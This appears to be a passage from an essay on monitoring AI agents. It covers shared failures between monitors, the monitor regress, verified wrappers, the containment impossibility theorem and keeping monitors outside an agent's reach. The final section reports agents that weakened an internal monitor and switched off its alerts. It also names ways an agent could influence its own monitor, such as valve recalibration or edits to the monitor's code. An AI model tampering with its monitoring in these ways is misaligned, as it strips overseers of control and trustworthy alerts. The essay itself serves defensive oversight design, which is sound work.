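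Developers still have good reasons to use a monitor from the agent's own model family. They already have the model, don't have to send confidential sessions to a competitor, and may find that it interprets the agent's work well. But these reasons don't justify using only that kind of monitor. In the valve manual example, a flow meter would be a better second monitor than another language model because its readings don't depend on interpreting the manual.

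Operators can measure how often two monitors miss the same faults by testing both on the same set. If each misses 100 out of 1,000 faults, the expected number missed by both is about 10 when the monitors fail independently and about 26 with the shared cause in the example. With only 100 faults, the expected numbers are 1 and 2.6, which are too close to distinguish. Operators therefore learn very little about whether two monitors fail together from a few dozen test cases.

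### Who monitors the monitor?

A company adds a monitor because it doesn't trust an agent to work alone. If the monitor is another agent built on a language model, it inherits the reliability limits of the agent it supervises, so by the same reasoning it needs its own monitor, which needs another, and so on. Rabanser and colleagues describe this as a potential regress.

Their experiments confirm those limits. They tested 15 models, released over about two years, on customer-service and general research tasks, and found that reliability improved much less than accuracy. They ran each task five times and scored its consistency as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of successful runs. A task that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds in four runs out of five scores 0.36. Even current frontier models were only modestly consistent. Many models also gave different results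 when the researchers rephrased the instructions without changing their meaning.

These tests were of agents doing tasks, but a monitor built on the same models would probably have similar problems. It might flag a session on one reading but not on the next. If it flags a particular abnormal session 80% of the time, and repeated readings are independent, three readings reduce the chance of missing it from 20% to 0.8%. But counting a single flag as enough also causes more false alarms. Repetition doesn't help with a session that the monitor gets wrong every time.

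The regress argument fails because a monitor can be simpler than whatever it watches. Checking is often much easier than doing. A few pages of code can verify that every move in a chess game is legal, even if both players are far stronger than the programmer. In the cooling plant, a rule that checks whether the standby pump is on doesn't need the ability to plan a week of maintenance. Engineers can test such a rule thoroughly enough that it doesn't need a monitor of its own.

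Rabanser and colleagues call this option a "verified wrapper", a small component that engineers can verify and that checks the output of a larger agent they can't. In one of their examples, the agent may pursue its user's goal but must never delete files outside its working directory. They leave open which properties such a component can check, how much delay is acceptable, and what should happen when it rejects the agent's output. Simplex partly answers the last question for systems that have a fallback controller.

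The chess comparison also shows the limits of simple checks. A program that verifies legal moves can't determine whether a legal move is a trap. Similarly, a rule can confirm that a maintenance script closes no valves at the wrong time, but not that its new calibration settings are sensible. For questions like that, the operator needs a capable reviewer, and any such reviewer, human or AI, will be fallible.

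A fallible reviewer can still be worth having, and the regress doesn't have to continue until the risk reaches zero. If one session in 10,000 is abnormal and a reviewer independently misses 10% of those, one session in 100,000 is abnormal and undetected. Whether that justifies another layer depends on the harm such a session could do. The estimate assumes that the reviewer's misses are independent, so this argument is strongest when the reviewer also has information that the agent doesn't control, such as network records and physical readings.

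Rabanser and colleagues found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because larger models have more ways to approach each task. A small monitor asked one narrow question, such as whether a script contacts an outside address, may therefore be more dependable than a large one asked whether the whole session looks acceptable.

### Is perfect monitoring mathematically impossible?

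In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues proved that no algorithm can decide, for every program and input, whether running that program on that input will harm people. They concluded that no algorithm can guarantee the containment of a superintelligent program, because that would require solving this problem.

The proof depends on the halting problem. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can decide, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. Suppose that a perfect harm checker did exist. Take any program *T* with an input *I*, and write a new program that does two things:

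1. It simulates *T* running on *I*, which is harmless in itself.
2. If the simulation stops, it does something harmful.

The new program causes harm exactly when *T* stops. A perfect harm checker would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible, so no such checker can exist.

The theorem is correct, but it rules out only a checker that gives the right answer about every program, which is much less than the title suggests. An operator can instead use a checker that approves only programs it can establish as safe and rejects the rest. Such a checker never has to let a harmful program through, though the theorem implies that it will reject some harmless ones. The cooling plant could, for instance, let the agent run only scripts that combine 20 approved operations and contain no open-ended loops. This would block some useful scripts, which an engineer could review individually.

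A runtime monitor also checks only the finite trace so far, which is easier than predicting everything a program might ever do. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* defines a compliant trace as one in which every step meets four conditions: the action is on the permitted list, the agent is working within its approved subject areas, every safety property holds, and every regulatory rule holds. If a session has 50 steps and the monitor applies 200 rules to each, it runs 10,000 checks, and the whole procedure finishes as long as each check does.

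This reply requires the operator to define the steps carefully. If one step in the trace is "run this script", the monitor must again judge a program before it runs, and the theorem applies. The monitor therefore needs to check each command the script issues before that command takes effect. It must also be able to evaluate its rules from its readings, and the rules must be able to reach a verdict on a finite trace.

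The theorem is therefore a good reason to distrust anyone who claims their monitor catches every harmful action and blocks no harmless ones. Operators of real systems will have trouble with missing telemetry, shared faults and poorly chosen rules long before they reach the limits of computation.

### Keeping the monitor outside the agent's reach

ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Flags AI Misalignment As Agents Turned Off Safety Alerts* (2026) reports an October 2026 disclosure by OpenAI that its agents had weakened an internal monitoring system and turned off some of its alerts while working on two internal coding tasks. Even an accurate monitor offers little protection if the agent has permission to change it.

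An operator can check whether an agent could interfere with its monitor by making two lists and confirming that nothing appears on both. The first list contains everything the agent can modify, directly or through a script. The second contains everything the monitor depends on, including its code, thresholds, sensors, calibration data, network connection and the list of people who receive its alerts.

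The cooling plant would fail this check. Its agent writes scripts that recalibrate valves, and recalibrating a valve can change the position reading that the monitor uses. No one intended to give the agent influence over its own monitor, but that influence came with permission to do ordinary maintenance. The operator could require an engineer to approve each recalibration, or give the monitor a second position sensor that the agent's scripts can't adjust.

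The rest of the list can be kept separate mostly through conventional security. The monitor should run on its own machine, under an account that the agent's credentials can't access. Telemetry should go to that machine, and the agent should have no way to edit it afterwards. Changes to thresholds and alerts should need approval from someone other than the person or agent who proposed them. The monitor should also send a regular signal, perhaps every ten seconds, to a separate system that alerts an engineer if the signal stops.

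This separation is harder to maintain at a company whose agents write most kinds of software, because the monitor is software too. If engineers ask an agent to fix a bug in the monitor, they let it change the monitor's code, and the only remaining safeguard is the person who reviews the change. The company can have people write the small part of the monitor that raises alarms and stops the agent, and let agents work on the rest, such as the dashboards. This is slower, but the part people write should be small enough for one person to write and another to read in full.
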